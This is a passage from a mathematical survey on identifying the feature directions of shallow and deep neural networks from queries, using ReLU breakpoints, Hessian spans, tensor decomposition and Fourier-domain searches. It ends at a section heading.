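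The active sides are easy to find when the weight vectors are linearly independent. The gradient in any region is then a unique combination of the recovered vectors, and the coefficients show which units are active there. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) use this fact in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* for networks without offsets, where moving from x to −x switches every active unit off and every inactive unit on. They query n suitable points in one region and the n opposite points, then solve 2n linear equations for the signs. Independence requires n ≤ d, so this step does not work for overcomplete features.

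### More units than dimensions

The experimenter can find the boundaries even when n > d. While one unit switches at a breakpoint, the others only have to stay on or off, so that their contributions cancel when the experimenter subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. They don't have to be zero, whereas they did when the experimenter isolated a feature along a coordinate axis. A thousand units in the plane produce a thousand breakpoints on a line, and the experimenter can examine each one separately if the gaps are wide enough.

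Milli and colleagues bound the chance that two breakpoints lie close together. They draw a starting point u and a direction v from a Gaussian distribution and search along the line u + tv. If the angle between two weight vectors has sine γ, the probability that their breakpoints lie within η of each other is at most about 4.3(η/γ)^(2/3), regardless of the dimension. There are about n²/2 pairs of units, so for a fixed γ the smallest gap is likely to be at least of the order of 1/n³. A given breakpoint has |t| > T with probability about 2/(πT), so with 100 units a search as far as T = 100 has a fair chance of missing one. Milli and colleagues search as far as n², which makes the ratio of search range to gap of the order of n⁵. The number of bisection steps depends only on the logarithm of this ratio. For 100 units, each breakpoint takes about 33 halvings, plus a few more that depend on γ and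 on the acceptable risk of failure.

Crowding more directions into the same space reduces γ. Among any n directions in the plane, at least two are within 180/n degrees of each other. The number of queries increases only slightly, but the experimenter has to measure over shorter and shorter distances.

A more serious problem is that bisection treats equal slopes at two points as evidence that there is no breakpoint between them. With independent weight vectors this is correct if the experimenter compares full gradients, since different sets of active units always have different sums. With n > d the sums can coincide. Consider

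f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

on the same line as before. The breakpoints are at t = 0, about 0.53 and 1.6. Before the first, every unit is inactive and f = 0. After the last, every unit is active, and they add up to x₁ + (x₂ − 1) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is also zero. A search that starts from t = −4 and t = 10 has its midpoint at t = 3, finds the same formula at all three points, and ends without a single breakpoint. The directions are well separated, with at least 45° between any two. This is the bump of Chen and colleagues again, made here from units with different directions.

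The coincidence disappears if any offset changes slightly. With −0.99 in place of −1 in the last unit, f equals −0.01 beyond the last breakpoint. The slopes at the two ends are still equal, but the formulas differ, so comparing formulas reveals that there is at least one breakpoint between the ends. Daniely and Granot compare formulas for this reason, and assume that no two pieces along the line have the same formula.

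### Crowded breakpoints

When two breakpoints are too close together for the search to separate, the measured jump is the sum of two jumps. In the first example, an experimenter who measures only at t = 1.5 and t = 2 skips over the breakpoints of both the second and third units and gets (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), which is not the direction of any unit. The formulas from the two sides meet at t = 2.4, where f has no breakpoint, so measuring the slope on each side of 2.4 would reveal the mistake.

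If two boundaries coincide exactly, they cannot be separated. A pair p·ReLU(z) + q·ReLU(−z) produces a single jump in slope proportional to p + q, and the rest of its effect is linear. This does not harm feature recovery, because the pair is one ridge function. If q = −p, the pair has no breakpoint and equals pz.

Units are hard to separate when their boundaries almost coincide, and Chen and colleagues do not try to. They cut a long segment of a random line into short intervals of equal length, measure the gradient and the formula of f at the middle of each, and take the difference for every pair of intervals. Each difference is a candidate unit. They then use linear regression to fit f with a weighted sum of the candidates plus a linear term.

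Using every pair of intervals removes the need to know where a crowded group begins and ends, because some pair has one interval just before the group and one just after it. The difference for that pair is the group's total jump. Chen and colleagues prove that this is enough. When units have almost the same boundary, few Gaussian inputs fall between their boundaries. On all other inputs, the group behaves like a linear function or like at most two units that share one boundary and face opposite ways.

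Most of the candidates are not units of f. The four gradients in the first example are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 1). They give six differences up to sign, three of which belong to real units. The regression may use the other three too, because it is optimized only to fit f. In the proof, reducing the error also requires many more candidates, because the interval length shrinks with the 9/2 power of the typical error. Halving the error multiplies the number of intervals by more than 20 and the number of candidates by about 500 or more.

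### Exact recovery and approximation

The published theorems differ in their assumptions and in what counts as recovery. A fourth work, *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019), covers networks with any number of hidden layers. All four assume exact answers to queries. In the table, p is the accepted probability of failure and N is the total number of units in all layers.

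| Work | Networks covered | Value queries | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | One hidden layer without offsets; linearly independent weight vectors, so n ≤ d | Order of dn·log(n/p) | An exact copy of f, including every unit |
| Daniely and Granot | One hidden layer of any width; δ-regular weights | Order of n·log(1/δ) + nd | An exact copy of f: every unit up to its active side, plus a linear remainder |
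| Chen and colleagues | One hidden layer of any width; bounds on the sizes of weights and offsets | Polynomial in d, n, the bounds, 1/ε′ and log(1/p) | A network with mean squared error at most ε′ on Gaussian inputs |
| Rolnick and Körding | Any depth; boundaries of connected units meet; a set of exceptional networks excluded | Order of d·N·log n expected for the first layer, without proof | The weights and offsets, up to the order and scaling of units |

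Milli and colleagues were interested in services that explain a prediction by showing the model's gradient. An answer that includes the gradient can replace about d ordinary queries, so their method needs only on the order of n·log(n/p) queries to such a service. This is close to the minimum, since the network has about nd parameters and each gradient reveals about d numbers. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, avoid the limit n ≤ d for the ReLU part of a one-layer Transformer, but they assume other conditions.

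Daniely and Granot's theorem answers the overcomplete question for ReLU features. Their δ-regularity condition has several requirements. Along each coordinate axis, the breakpoints lie at distances between δ and 1/δ from the origin, every straight piece is at least δ long, and no two pieces have the same formula. No boundary is within δ of being parallel to an axis. Finally, the sine of the angle between any two boundaries is at least δ, the separation condition that Liu states with γ. This separation condition excludes two units with the same direction and different offsets, so under these assumptions each unit is its own feature. For 1,000 units in 100 dimensions and δ = 10⁻⁶, the query count is about 120,000, up to a constant factor, for a network with about 101,000 weights and offsets.

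Daniely and Granot call the condition mild because the networks that are not regular for any δ form a set of measure zero. They also prove that adding a random number between −2⁻ᵈ and 2⁻ᵈ to every weight almost always makes a network regular, with a δ that keeps the algorithm polynomial. This argument depends on exact arithmetic, because with d = 100 the added numbers are below 10⁻³⁰, and double-precision numbers carry only about 16 digits, so rounding would usually erase them. The theorem shows that exceptional networks are rare, but not that a typical network is easy to measure on a computer. Daniely and Granot warn that the limited number of output bits may spoil the reconstruction when δ is very small.

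Chen and colleagues do not assume regularity, so their networks may contain arbitrarily narrow bumps. They therefore guarantee a small average error on Gaussian inputs rather than recovery of the units, which means their algorithm may miss anything that has little effect on those inputs. Even this guarantee requires a number of queries polynomial in 1/ε′, because some query must still land on a bump that is just wide enough to matter. Daniely and Granot's query count can depend on log(1/δ) only because regularity excludes bumps.

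The difference between the two guarantees is large for someone who wants to know which features a network uses. Chen and colleagues' network may predict f very well while containing directions that f does not have and lacking a pair of strong features that nearly cancel. Daniely and Granot point out that even the number of units cannot be determined from an approximate copy. High predictive accuracy is even weaker evidence. In an experiment separate from their theorem, Milli and colleagues trained a new network to imitate one that classifies handwritten digits. The copy needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries, but that accuracy does not show whether any weight vector matched.

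### A second hidden layer

A deeper ReLU network is also piecewise linear, but the boundaries of its later units bend. Suppose that near x₁ = 0 the input to a second-layer unit is x₂ + c·ReLU(x₁) − 1. Its boundary is x₂ = 1 for x₁ < 0, where the first-layer unit is inactive, and cx₁ + x₂ = 1 for x₁ > 0. The boundary bends at x₁ = 0, and the size of the bend gives the weight c between the two units.

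Rolnick and Körding's method uses these bends. They prove that, outside a set of measure zero, a boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, provided that f has a different formula in each region. To find the first layer, they search along random lines far from the origin, where boundaries are less crowded. They fit a hyperplane around each breakpoint and test distant points on it. If f has a corner at all these points, the boundary is flat everywhere and belongs to the first layer. The method then follows the remaining boundaries from bend to bend to find the next layer's weights, and solves a system of linear equations to find the side of its boundary on which each unit in the previous layer is active.

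This requires the boundaries of connected units to meet, which doesn't always happen. If a second-layer unit is inactive whenever a certain first-layer unit is active, small changes to the weight between them don't affect the output, so queries cannot determine it. Rolnick and Körding recovered first layers with very small errors in experiments on random networks and on networks trained to classify handwritten digits or memorise 1,000 random points. In networks with two layers, they also recovered all but a small fraction of the second-layer weights. Their theorem shows that the method is correct when its conditions hold, but does not bound the running time for every such network.

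Daniely and Granot give a polynomial bound for two hidden layers, again for δ-regular networks. The first layer must have at most d units, and a small change in any first-layer output must always change the final output. The second condition holds for most networks whose second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. Daniely and Granot identify the flat boundaries much as Rolnick and Körding do. To find the active side of a first-layer unit, they move perpendicular to the other units' weight vectors, so that only this unit's input changes, and check on which side the output changes. Once they have the first layer, they can choose an x that makes it produce any list of non-negative numbers, so they can query the second layer directly and recover it as a network with one hidden layer.

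The second layer can have more units than the first, so its features may be overcomplete in its input space. The first layer can have at most d units, because beyond that both the perpendicular moves and the free choice of its outputs fail. The section "What chosen queries add to random samples, and how far they reach beyond one layer" covers attention layers and the known limits for deeper networks.

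### Noisy answers and smooth responses

Errors in the answers affect every stage of the recovery. If each answer may be wrong by up to ε, a gradient entry measured over a step of length s may be wrong by up to 2ε/s. The step can't be made arbitrarily long to reduce this error, because a step longer than the distance to the nearest boundary may mix two regions. In the first example, the middle of the piece between the second and third breakpoints is 0.067 from a boundary. An error of 0.001 in the answers can then change a gradient entry by 0.03, which is small compared with jumps of size 1 and 2. An error of 0.05 can change it by 1.5, which makes jumps indistinguishable from noise. If 100 units leave gaps of about 10⁻⁶, the errors in the answers must be smaller than 10⁻⁶.

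Noise also affects bisection, which depends on deciding whether two slopes are equal. The experimenter has to set a threshold for how much the slopes must differ, and misses units whose weights are too small to reach it. Rolnick and Körding state that their method is not robust to noise, and that a network's owner could defeat it by adding noise to the outputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to prove that such a defence makes extraction hard. Neither work shows that small errors make recovery impossible, and Liu's algorithm, which does not search for points where the slope changes, tolerates polynomially small errors.

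The method extends to any piecewise linear response. A response with three corners produces three parallel boundaries, which the experimenter can group into one feature. Smooth responses have no corners to find. If we replace each ReLU in the first example with log(1 + eᶻ), each unit's slope rises gradually, from 0.02 to 0.98 as z goes from −4 to 4. The three breakpoints were less than 2 apart on the line, so these rises overlap almost completely, and the difference between the gradients at any two points mixes all three weight vectors. But each unit still curves only along the direction of its own weight vector, and second derivatives measure that curvature.

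## Recovering features from second and higher derivatives

Differentiating a single feature σ(v·x) with respect to the coordinate xⱼ gives σ′(v·x)vⱼ, and differentiating again with respect to xₖ gives σ″(v·x)vⱼvₖ. The Hessian of f, which is the d × d matrix of all its second derivatives, is therefore

H(x) = σ₁″(v₁·x)v₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₙ″(vₙ·x)vₙvₙᵀ

where vvᵀ is the matrix with vⱼvₖ in row j and column k. Moving x changes the n coefficients, but the n matrices stay the same. Each matrix vᵢvᵢᵀ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one vector, and that vector is the feature direction up to sign. Linear terms, which can move between responses without changing f, have no second derivative and drop out.

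### From queries to a span of matrices

To measure one entry of the Hessian, the experimenter queries four points and computes

[f(x + seⱼ + seₖ) − f(x + seⱼ) − f(x + seₖ) + f(x)] / s²

where eⱼ is the unit vector along coordinate j and s is a small step. This is the four-corner combination that isolated a response in the triangle, taken over a much smaller parallelogram. Different entries share corners, so a whole Hessian takes (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 queries, which is 10 in three dimensions and 1,326 in fifty.

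One Hessian is not enough to find the directions, because a symmetric matrix can be written as a weighted sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. But the Hessians at different points are all weighted sums of the same n matrices, v₁v₁ᵀ, …, vₙvₙᵀ, so they lie in a space of at most n dimensions. The experimenter collects many Hessians, writes each one as a list of d² numbers, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the n dimensions in which they vary most. The experimenter then searches the space spanned by these dimensions for rank-one matrices.

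Each Hessian adds at most one dimension to the span, so at least n Hessians are necessary when the n matrices are independent. Hessians at enough random points will fill the span unless some constants cᵢ, not all zero, satisfy c₁σ₁″(v₁·x) + … + cₙσₙ″(vₙ·x) = 0 at every x. This is a sum of ridge functions in non-parallel directions, so by Buhmann and Pinkus's theorem, every σᵢ″ with a nonzero cᵢ would be a polynomial, and so would σᵢ. Therefore, if none of the responses σᵢ is a polynomial, Hessians at enough random points will fill the span.

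The theorem doesn't specify how many Hessians this takes or how accurate they must be. In their 2022 paper on wide networks, Fornasier and colleagues assume a lower bound α on how strongly random Hessians vary in every dimension of the span. They sketch how one might prove such a bound but don't prove it. The error in their recovered directions is at most proportional to α^(−1/4) times the square root of the error in the derivatives, so halving this error bound requires derivatives four times as accurate.

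Accurate second derivatives are hard to get from inexact answers. If each answer can be off by up to ε, an entry of the Hessian can be off by up to 4ε/s², where s is the step size. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and s = 0.01, this error can reach 0.04, compared with 0.0002 for an entry of the gradient. A longer step reduces this error but increases the error from treating σ″ as constant over the step.

### How many directions a span can determine

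Take d = 3 and the four directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), whose lengths do not matter here. The first three contribute only to the diagonal of a matrix, and the fourth contributes equally to every entry. Their span therefore consists of the symmetric matrices whose three entries above the diagonal are equal. If bbᵀ is one of these matrices, then

b₁b₂ = b₁b₃ = b₂b₃

If this common value is zero, at least two entries of b are zero, so b lies along an axis. If it is nonzero, all three entries are equal, so b is parallel to (1, 1, 1). The four features are therefore the only solutions, and knowing the span is enough to recover them all.

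Now add a fifth direction, (1, 2, 3). Its matrix has the entries 2, 3 and 6 above the diagonal, so the span now contains every symmetric matrix in which these entries are a combination of (1, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 6). That leaves one equation:

3b₁b₂ − 4b₁b₃ + b₂b₃ = 0

All five features satisfy it, but so does a curve of other directions, such as (1, −2, −1), and the span contains nothing that distinguishes these directions from the features.

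The same count works in any dimension. A direction b in d dimensions has d − 1 degrees of freedom, because its length doesn't matter. Symmetric d × d matrices form a space of d(d + 1)/2 dimensions, so requiring bbᵀ to lie in an n-dimensional span imposes d(d + 1)/2 − n equations on b. When there are more equations than degrees of freedom, we expect the features to be the only solutions. This holds for n up to d(d − 1)/2, or nearly d²/2 when d is large.

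With one more feature the two numbers are equal, and typical directions give 2^(d−1) solutions, counting complex ones. In three dimensions there are four solutions, and all of them are features. In four dimensions there are eight solutions but only seven features. Non-real solutions come in pairs, so the eighth solution is real and looks exactly like a feature.

Wang and Seigal prove that this count is correct for generic directions, meaning all except a set of measure zero. Their limit of 45 sources for ten microphones comes from the same rank-one condition. With one feature more than the limit, the parity argument shows that there is always a false direction if the dimension leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, except in the trivial one-dimensional case. In six, seven or ten dimensions, whether there is a false direction depends on the feature directions, because all the extra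 solutions may be non-real.

In the plane, this method can recover at most two features. The three matrices of the triangle from the first section span all symmetric 2 × 2 matrices, so the method can't recover even the smallest overcomplete example. The function f still determines those three directions if the responses are Lipschitz and nonlinear. Taking the span loses this information because it discards how the coefficients change from point to point.

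### Searching the span

Below the limit, the experimenter still has to find n particular directions on a sphere. Fornasier and colleagues do this with the subspace power method. The height at a unit vector u is defined as the squared length of the projection of uuᵀ onto the span. It is 1 if uuᵀ lies in the span and less than 1 otherwise. In the example with four directions, the height is 1 at each feature and 2/3 halfway between two coordinate axes. Starting from a random u, the method projects uuᵀ onto the span, multiplies the resulting matrix by u, moves u a little way towards the product and rescales u to length one. It repeats these steps until u stops changing.

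Each run climbs to one peak, often one that an earlier run already found. If all n features are equally likely to be found, finding every one takes about n(ln n + 0.58) successful runs on average, or roughly 7,500 for a thousand features. A false peak is easy to recognise when the span is accurate, because its height is below 1. When n is much larger than d, there is no guarantee of how often runs reach true peaks, which is the missing guarantee mentioned in the first section.

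The landscape also flattens as the span fills the space of matrices. With 1,000 random features in 50 dimensions, the average height over all directions is already nearly 0.8. Even so, in experiments with tanh activations, Fornasier and colleagues estimated about 3,900 Hessians for a network of this size and recovered all the weights and offsets in each of ten repetitions. Finding the weights took less than two minutes on one graphics processor. They also used gradient descent to train a second network of the same shape to imitate the first, but this had not recovered the parameters after 50 minutes with any of the several learning rates they tried.

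### Third and higher derivatives

The third derivatives of f form a d × d × d table of numbers, called a tensor of order three. For a sum of ridge functions it equals

σ₁‴(v₁·x) v₁⊗v₁⊗v₁ + … + σₙ‴(vₙ·x) vₙ⊗vₙ⊗vₙ

where the entry of v⊗v⊗v at position (j, k, l) is vⱼvₖvₗ. Higher derivatives follow the same pattern with more factors.

A tensor of third derivatives can determine directions that a single matrix of second derivatives cannot. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of vvᵀ over any perpendicular pair of unit vectors, so it doesn't determine which pair produced it. No pair of directions other than e₁ and e₂ gives the third-derivative tensor e₁⊗e₁⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₂⊗e₂ as a sum of terms v⊗v⊗v.

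Joseph Kruskal published a general condition for this kind of uniqueness in 1977. Let K be the largest number such that every K of the directions are linearly independent. If all the coefficients are nonzero and

3K ≥ 2n + 2

then no other set of n terms adds up to the same third-order tensor. Typical directions in d dimensions have K = d when n is at least d, so the condition allows n up to (3d − 2)/2, or 14 features in ten dimensions.

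Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and higher orders allow more features. Wang and Seigal use a later theorem that, apart from a few small exceptions, a typical order-four tensor that is a sum of fewer than (d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/24 terms has only one decomposition. This allows 71 features in ten dimensions. They apply the theorem to the fourth cumulant of the recordings, which equals the fourth derivative of the log-characteristic function at zero. A Gaussian source contributes only a quadratic to that function, so it disappears from the fourth derivative. Their algorithm first decomposes the cumulant to find the mixing matrix's columns for the non-Gaussian sources. It then adds the covariance matrix to the span of the known rank-one matrices and searches the enlarged span for one more rank-one matrix, which belongs to the Gaussian source.

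### Decomposing tensors in polynomial time

A unique decomposition may still be hard to find, and decomposing tensors is NP-hard in general. When the directions are linearly independent, however, an old method usually credited to Robert Jennrich finds them with ordinary matrix algebra. Suppose n = d, and let V be the matrix whose columns are the directions. The Hessians at two points x and y are VDₓVᵀ and VD_yVᵀ, where the diagonal matrices Dₓ and D_y hold the second derivatives of the responses at those points. If none of these derivatives is zero at y, then

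H(x)H(y)⁻¹ = V(DₓD_y⁻¹)V⁻¹

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the feature directions, and its eigenvalues are the ratios σᵢ″(vᵢ·x)/σᵢ″(vᵢ·y). As long as the ratios differ, two exact Hessians are enough to find every direction.

When n > d, V has no inverse, but fourth derivatives can still be used to recover the features. They form a d² × d² matrix whose rows and columns are each labelled by a pair of coordinates. This matrix is a weighted sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ, where wᵢ lists the d² products of two entries of vᵢ. The wᵢ lie in a space of d(d + 1)/2 dimensions, so typically up to that many of them can be independent. The same eigenvector calculation at two points, with a pseudo-inverse in place of the inverse, then finds every wᵢ, and each wᵢ gives vᵢ up to sign.

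This makes the triangle recoverable, because its three vectors wᵢ are independent. Derivatives of order 2k raise the limit further, to roughly dᵏ/k! when d is large. Every finite set of non-parallel directions falls within the limit for some k, but k may have to be large. In the plane, n directions require k = n − 1, so five directions, such as those of a pentagon, require eighth derivatives.

Fornasier and colleagues mention evidence from Marco Mondelli and Andrea Montanari that recovery is hard on average when n is between d^(3/2) and d². Mondelli and Montanari studied random samples and cubic responses. The fourth derivative of a cubic is zero, so their result does not rule out the calculation above.

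The practical obstacle is accuracy, because a finite difference of order m with step s can multiply an error in the answers by as much as 2ᵐ/sᵐ. With a step of 0.1 and answers wrong by 10⁻⁶, second derivatives may be wrong by 0.0004 and fourth derivatives by 0.16. The error in the pentagon's eighth derivatives could exceed 25,000.

Errors do more damage when feature directions are nearly parallel, because their rank-one matrices are almost linearly dependent. For example, three unit vectors in the plane could lie at angles of −1°, 0° and 1°. Adding the matrices of the outer two and subtracting twice the middle one leaves a matrix whose largest entry is 2 sin²1°, or about 0.0006. If the second derivatives of the three responses are 1, −2 and 1 at some point, the features almost vanish from the Hessian there. In general, the matrices of two directions separated by a small angle γ can cancel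 to order γ, and those of three equally close directions to order γ². If the errors in the Hessians are larger than this, the dimension of the span can't be determined from them.

Tensors have a further problem, which Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies (2019) raise in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples*. Some tensors are limits of sums with fewer terms than they have themselves. For example, consider two features with strong, opposite responses along nearly parallel lines:

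[σ((a + tb)·x) − σ(a·x)] / t

As t shrinks, their third-derivative tensors can approach one that takes three terms to write exactly. Two-term approximations can get arbitrarily close to this limit, but none is the best, because each closer one needs a smaller angle between the two terms' directions and larger coefficients. Liu's bounds on L and γ exclude this sequence. Fornasier and colleagues avoid the problem by using only matrices, and they search the span of many Hessians because any single matrix or tensor might have an unstable decomposition.

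### From one ridge function to many

Query-based methods began with a single feature, f(x) = g(a·x). Its gradient is g′(a·x)a, so d + 1 queries near any point where g′ is not zero are enough to estimate the direction of a. Albert Cohen, Ingrid Daubechies and colleagues studied the case where a has non-negative entries that sum to one. In that case, a·x = t at the point x = (t, …, t), so queries along the diagonal give g(t) even when a is unknown. According to Keiper (2017), in *Approximation of Generalized Ridge Functions in High Dimensions*, their method is nearly as accurate as approximating a continuous function of one variable.

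Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral (2010), in *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions*, allow entries of either sign and more than one direction. Their function is f(x) = g(Ax), where the rows of A are n directions and g can be any smooth function of the n projections. The gradients of f span the same subspace as the directions, but they don't identify the individual directions, because rotating the directions within the subspace and adjusting g to match leaves f unchanged. Recovering individual features requires also assuming that f is a sum of ridge functions.

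The 2019 paper makes this assumption, with n ≤ d. It starts by using gradients to find the subspace that contains the directions. The experimenter can then restrict f to that subspace and measure n × n Hessians instead of d × d ones. With 20 features in 1,000 dimensions, a gradient and a restricted Hessian together take 1,232 queries, whereas a full Hessian takes 501,501. The method then changes coordinates to make the directions nearly perpendicular, which is called whitening. Finally, it considers the matrices in the span whose squared entries add up to at most one, and looks for the one with the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. This absolute value reaches 1 only when the matrix has rank one.

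Two of these steps fail when the features are overcomplete (n > d). The gradients of a typical f then span the whole space, so the problem can't be reduced to a smaller subspace, and no change of coordinates can make more than d directions perpendicular. The 2022 method therefore works with full Hessians and relies on the directions being random, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular without whitening.

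| | Fornasier and colleagues, 2010 | Fornasier and colleagues, 2019 | Fornasier and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | n much smaller than d | n ≤ d | n·log²n at most of the order of d² |
| Responses | Unknown, with two bounded derivatives | Unknown, with three continuous derivatives | One known activation with three bounded derivatives; bounded offsets |
| Directions | Arbitrary, but with few large entries | Linearly independent | Random |
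| Variation of f | Gradients vary in all n dimensions | Gradients and Hessians vary in all n dimensions | Hessians vary in all n dimensions |
| Queries | N(M + 1), for M random steps from each of N points | N[(d + 1) + (n + 1)(n + 2)/2], for N points | Order of d·n²·log²n |
| What the method returns | The subspace, and a copy of f | Each direction up to sign, and a copy of f | Every weight vector and offset |

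In the 2010 method, M can be far smaller than d because compressed sensing can reconstruct a vector with few large entries from fewer measurements than the vector has entries.

In the 2019 theorem, the number of points N has to grow roughly like n²·log n to make failure unlikely, but the experiments suggest that fewer points are enough. Fornasier and colleagues tested networks of 20 tanh neurons in 20 dimensions, with 60 trials for each setting. About 20 Hessians, the minimum for any method based on the span, were enough to recover all the directions with high probability. Recovery still worked when the directions were typically almost 40 degrees away from the nearest perpendicular set, much further than the theory allows before whitening.

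Both later theorems assume exact answers. The 2022 theorem also assumes that the experimenter knows n and the activation. Once the experimenter has found a neuron's direction, they use the activation to find its sign and offset. The activation's second derivative must be strictly increasing or decreasing over the range of the offsets, so the offsets must lie within about ±0.66 for tanh and ±1.32 for the sigmoid.

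### Responses and directions that the theorems leave out

All these methods require the experimenter to find points where the derivatives are not close to zero. The 2010 paper gives an example where such points are hard to find. Its response g(y) equals 8(y − ½)³ for y above ½ and zero below it, so on the unit sphere f(x) = g(a·x) is nonzero only in the cap around a where a·x exceeds ½. In high dimensions this cap covers an exponentially small part of the sphere, and exponentially many such caps fit without overlapping. An experimenter who has received only zeros cannot rule out any cap they have not queried.

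In *Entropy and sampling numbers of classes of ridge functions*, Mayer, Ullrich and Vybíral (2013) prove that this problem occurs at every finite degree of smoothness. It disappears if the slope of the response at the origin has a known lower bound, because the experimenter can then find the vector *a* from the gradient there. They also show that the whole class of ridge functions is essentially as compact as the class of one-variable functions with the same smoothness. There are therefore relatively few candidates to tell apart, but value queries are a poor way to distinguish them.

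These results apply when the experimenter must stay inside the unit ball. At a random point at distance √d from the origin, a·x is roughly standard normal, so it exceeds ½ about 31% of the time. If f keeps the same form that far out, a few queries there would detect the feature. Liu's permission to query outside the target ball therefore matters here as well as for the quadratic responses discussed earlier.

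Rough responses cause the opposite difficulty. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero except at its corner, where it doesn't exist. With a step of length s, the four-point formula gives zero unless a boundary passes between the points, in which case it can give a number as large as 1/s. One way to smooth f is to average it over random points near x, which turns each ridge function into a smoother one along the same direction. But this takes many more queries, and the theorems above don't cover it for overcomplete features.

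The assumption of random directions is harder to replace. Among 1,000 random directions in 50 dimensions, the closest pair is typically about 50 degrees apart, but a trained network may represent related features along much closer directions. The 2019 theorem instead assumes independent directions, which allows smaller angles but requires n to be at most d.

For very large n, the number of queries becomes a problem before the limit of about d²/2 does. In 1,000 dimensions, a span of Hessians can determine up to 499,500 typical directions. But recovering 100,000 features would require at least 100,000 Hessians of 501,501 queries each, or about 50 billion queries. The superposition hypothesis allows the number of features to grow exponentially with d, so it would eventually exceed the limit for derivatives of any fixed order.

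## Finding feature directions by searching the Fourier transform

Derivatives describe f near a single point, so separating many features with them requires measuring finer and finer details there. The Fourier transform describes f over its whole domain as a sum of waves, and each feature contributes only waves along its own direction. Liu uses this to find the feature directions without requiring the responses to be smooth.

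### From lines to tubes

The Fourier transform assigns a complex number to every frequency vector y:

f̂(y) = (2π)^(−d/2) ∫ f(x) exp(−i y·x) dx

The size of f̂(y) measures how strongly the wave exp(i y·x) is present in f. This wave varies only along its frequency vector y. A ridge function σ(v·x) varies only along v, so it contains only waves whose frequency vectors are multiples of v. For example, sin(3v·x) consists of two waves, with frequencies 3v and −3v. Most responses σ contain a continuous range of waves, but their frequencies all lie on the line through the origin along v. The transform of a sum of n ridge functions is therefore zero except on n lines, one for each feature.

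Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, used this fact to prove that a network with two hidden layers and width polynomial in d can compute a function that no network with one hidden layer can approximate well unless its width is exponential in d. The function depends almost entirely on the distance from the origin, so its transform spreads over all directions. Narrow tubes around n lines cover only a fraction of order n·e^(−d) of a large sphere, which is too little to match that transform unless n is exponential in d. The small fraction also rules out finding the lines by testing random frequencies, the simplest method, because in 100 dimensions a random frequency would almost never land near a line.

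The integral for f̂ usually diverges, because f does not shrink far from the origin. Liu therefore multiplies f by a Gaussian window:

f^(ℓ)(x) = f(x) exp(−‖x‖²/2ℓ²)

For a single ridge function, we can work out the effect of the window exactly. Split x into its component s along v and a remainder z perpendicular to v. The response depends only on s, and the window is the product of a factor in s and a factor in z, so the integral splits in two. The integral over s is the one-dimensional transform of σ(s)exp(−s²/2ℓ²), which we can call S. The integral over z is the transform of a Gaussian of width ℓ, which is another Gaussian, of width 1/ℓ. If F is the transform of f^(ℓ), then

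F(y) = S(t) · ℓ^(d−1) · exp(−ℓ²r²/2)

where t = v·y is the position of y along the line and r is its distance from the line. At a distance of 1/ℓ the last factor is 0.61, and at 3/ℓ it is 0.01. The window has thickened the line into a tube about 1/ℓ wide. Eldan and Shamir chose a different window, which gives the tubes sharp edges. The Gaussian leaves the edges soft, but has the advantage that an experimenter can draw random points from it.

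All the tubes pass through the origin, where they overlap. Suppose the angle between v₁ and v₂ has sine γ = 0.1, and ℓ = 100. A point at frequency t along v₁ is 0.1t away from the line along v₂. At t = 0.5 the distance is 0.05, or five tube widths, and the formula multiplies the second feature's contribution by exp(−12.5), about 4×10⁻⁶. At t = 0.05 the distance is only half a width and the factor is 0.88, so the features are almost completely mixed. In general, two tubes separate only at frequencies well above 1/(ℓγ), which is 0.1 here. The search therefore has to leave out a region around the origin.

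### Responses with nothing away from the origin

Leaving out the origin would be a mistake if a feature had its whole transform there, as a cubic response does. Multiplying a function by z corresponds to differentiating its transform, so for σ(z) = z³ we can differentiate the transform of the window three times and get

|S(t)| = ℓ⁴ · |(ℓt)³ − 3ℓt| · exp(−(ℓt)²/2)

With ℓ = 100 and t = 0.5, the exponential is exp(−1250), which is effectively zero. Widening the window does not help, because it narrows the tubes and pulls the cubic's transform towards the origin at the same rate, so the feature stays inside the region where the tubes overlap. The same happens with any polynomial. This is how the ambiguity of the rotating quadratic features appears in frequency space.

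A Lipschitz response cannot be a curved polynomial on the whole real line, as the section on uniqueness explained, but the search needs a stronger statement than that. It needs a minimum amount of Fourier mass, the integral of |S(t)|², at frequencies where the tubes are separate. Liu proves this for responses with |σ(z)| ≤ 1 that vary by at least ε′ on [−R, R], which is what "non-degenerate" means in this part of the argument. Some of the mass must then lie at frequencies of at least

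a = (ε′/8) · √(1/(Rℓ))

The proof starts from the fact that a function that changes by ε′ within an interval of length 2R must be steep somewhere. Even after windowing and slight smoothing, the integral of its squared slope is at least ε′²/(8R). This integral is also the Fourier mass weighted by t², where t is the frequency. The total mass is at most ℓ√π, so frequencies below a contribute at most a²ℓ√π, which is less than a quarter of this minimum. The rest must come from higher frequencies. A similar estimate shows that enough of it lies below B = 4ℓ·log(ℓR/ε′), so the range to search is finite.

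As the window widens, a shrinks like 1/√ℓ, while the region where the tubes overlap shrinks faster, like 1/ℓ. A wide enough window therefore reveals every non-degenerate response, but the required width can be very large in the worst case. At frequency a, the lines of two features are aγ apart, which exceeds the tube width only when ℓ is greater than 64R/(ε′γ)², or 640,000 for R = 1 and ε′ = γ = 0.1. Familiar responses are much easier to find. With ℓ = 100, a tanh response has about 0.6% of its mass beyond frequency 0.5, where a neighbour at γ = 0.1 has almost no effect.

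### Measuring the mass of a slice

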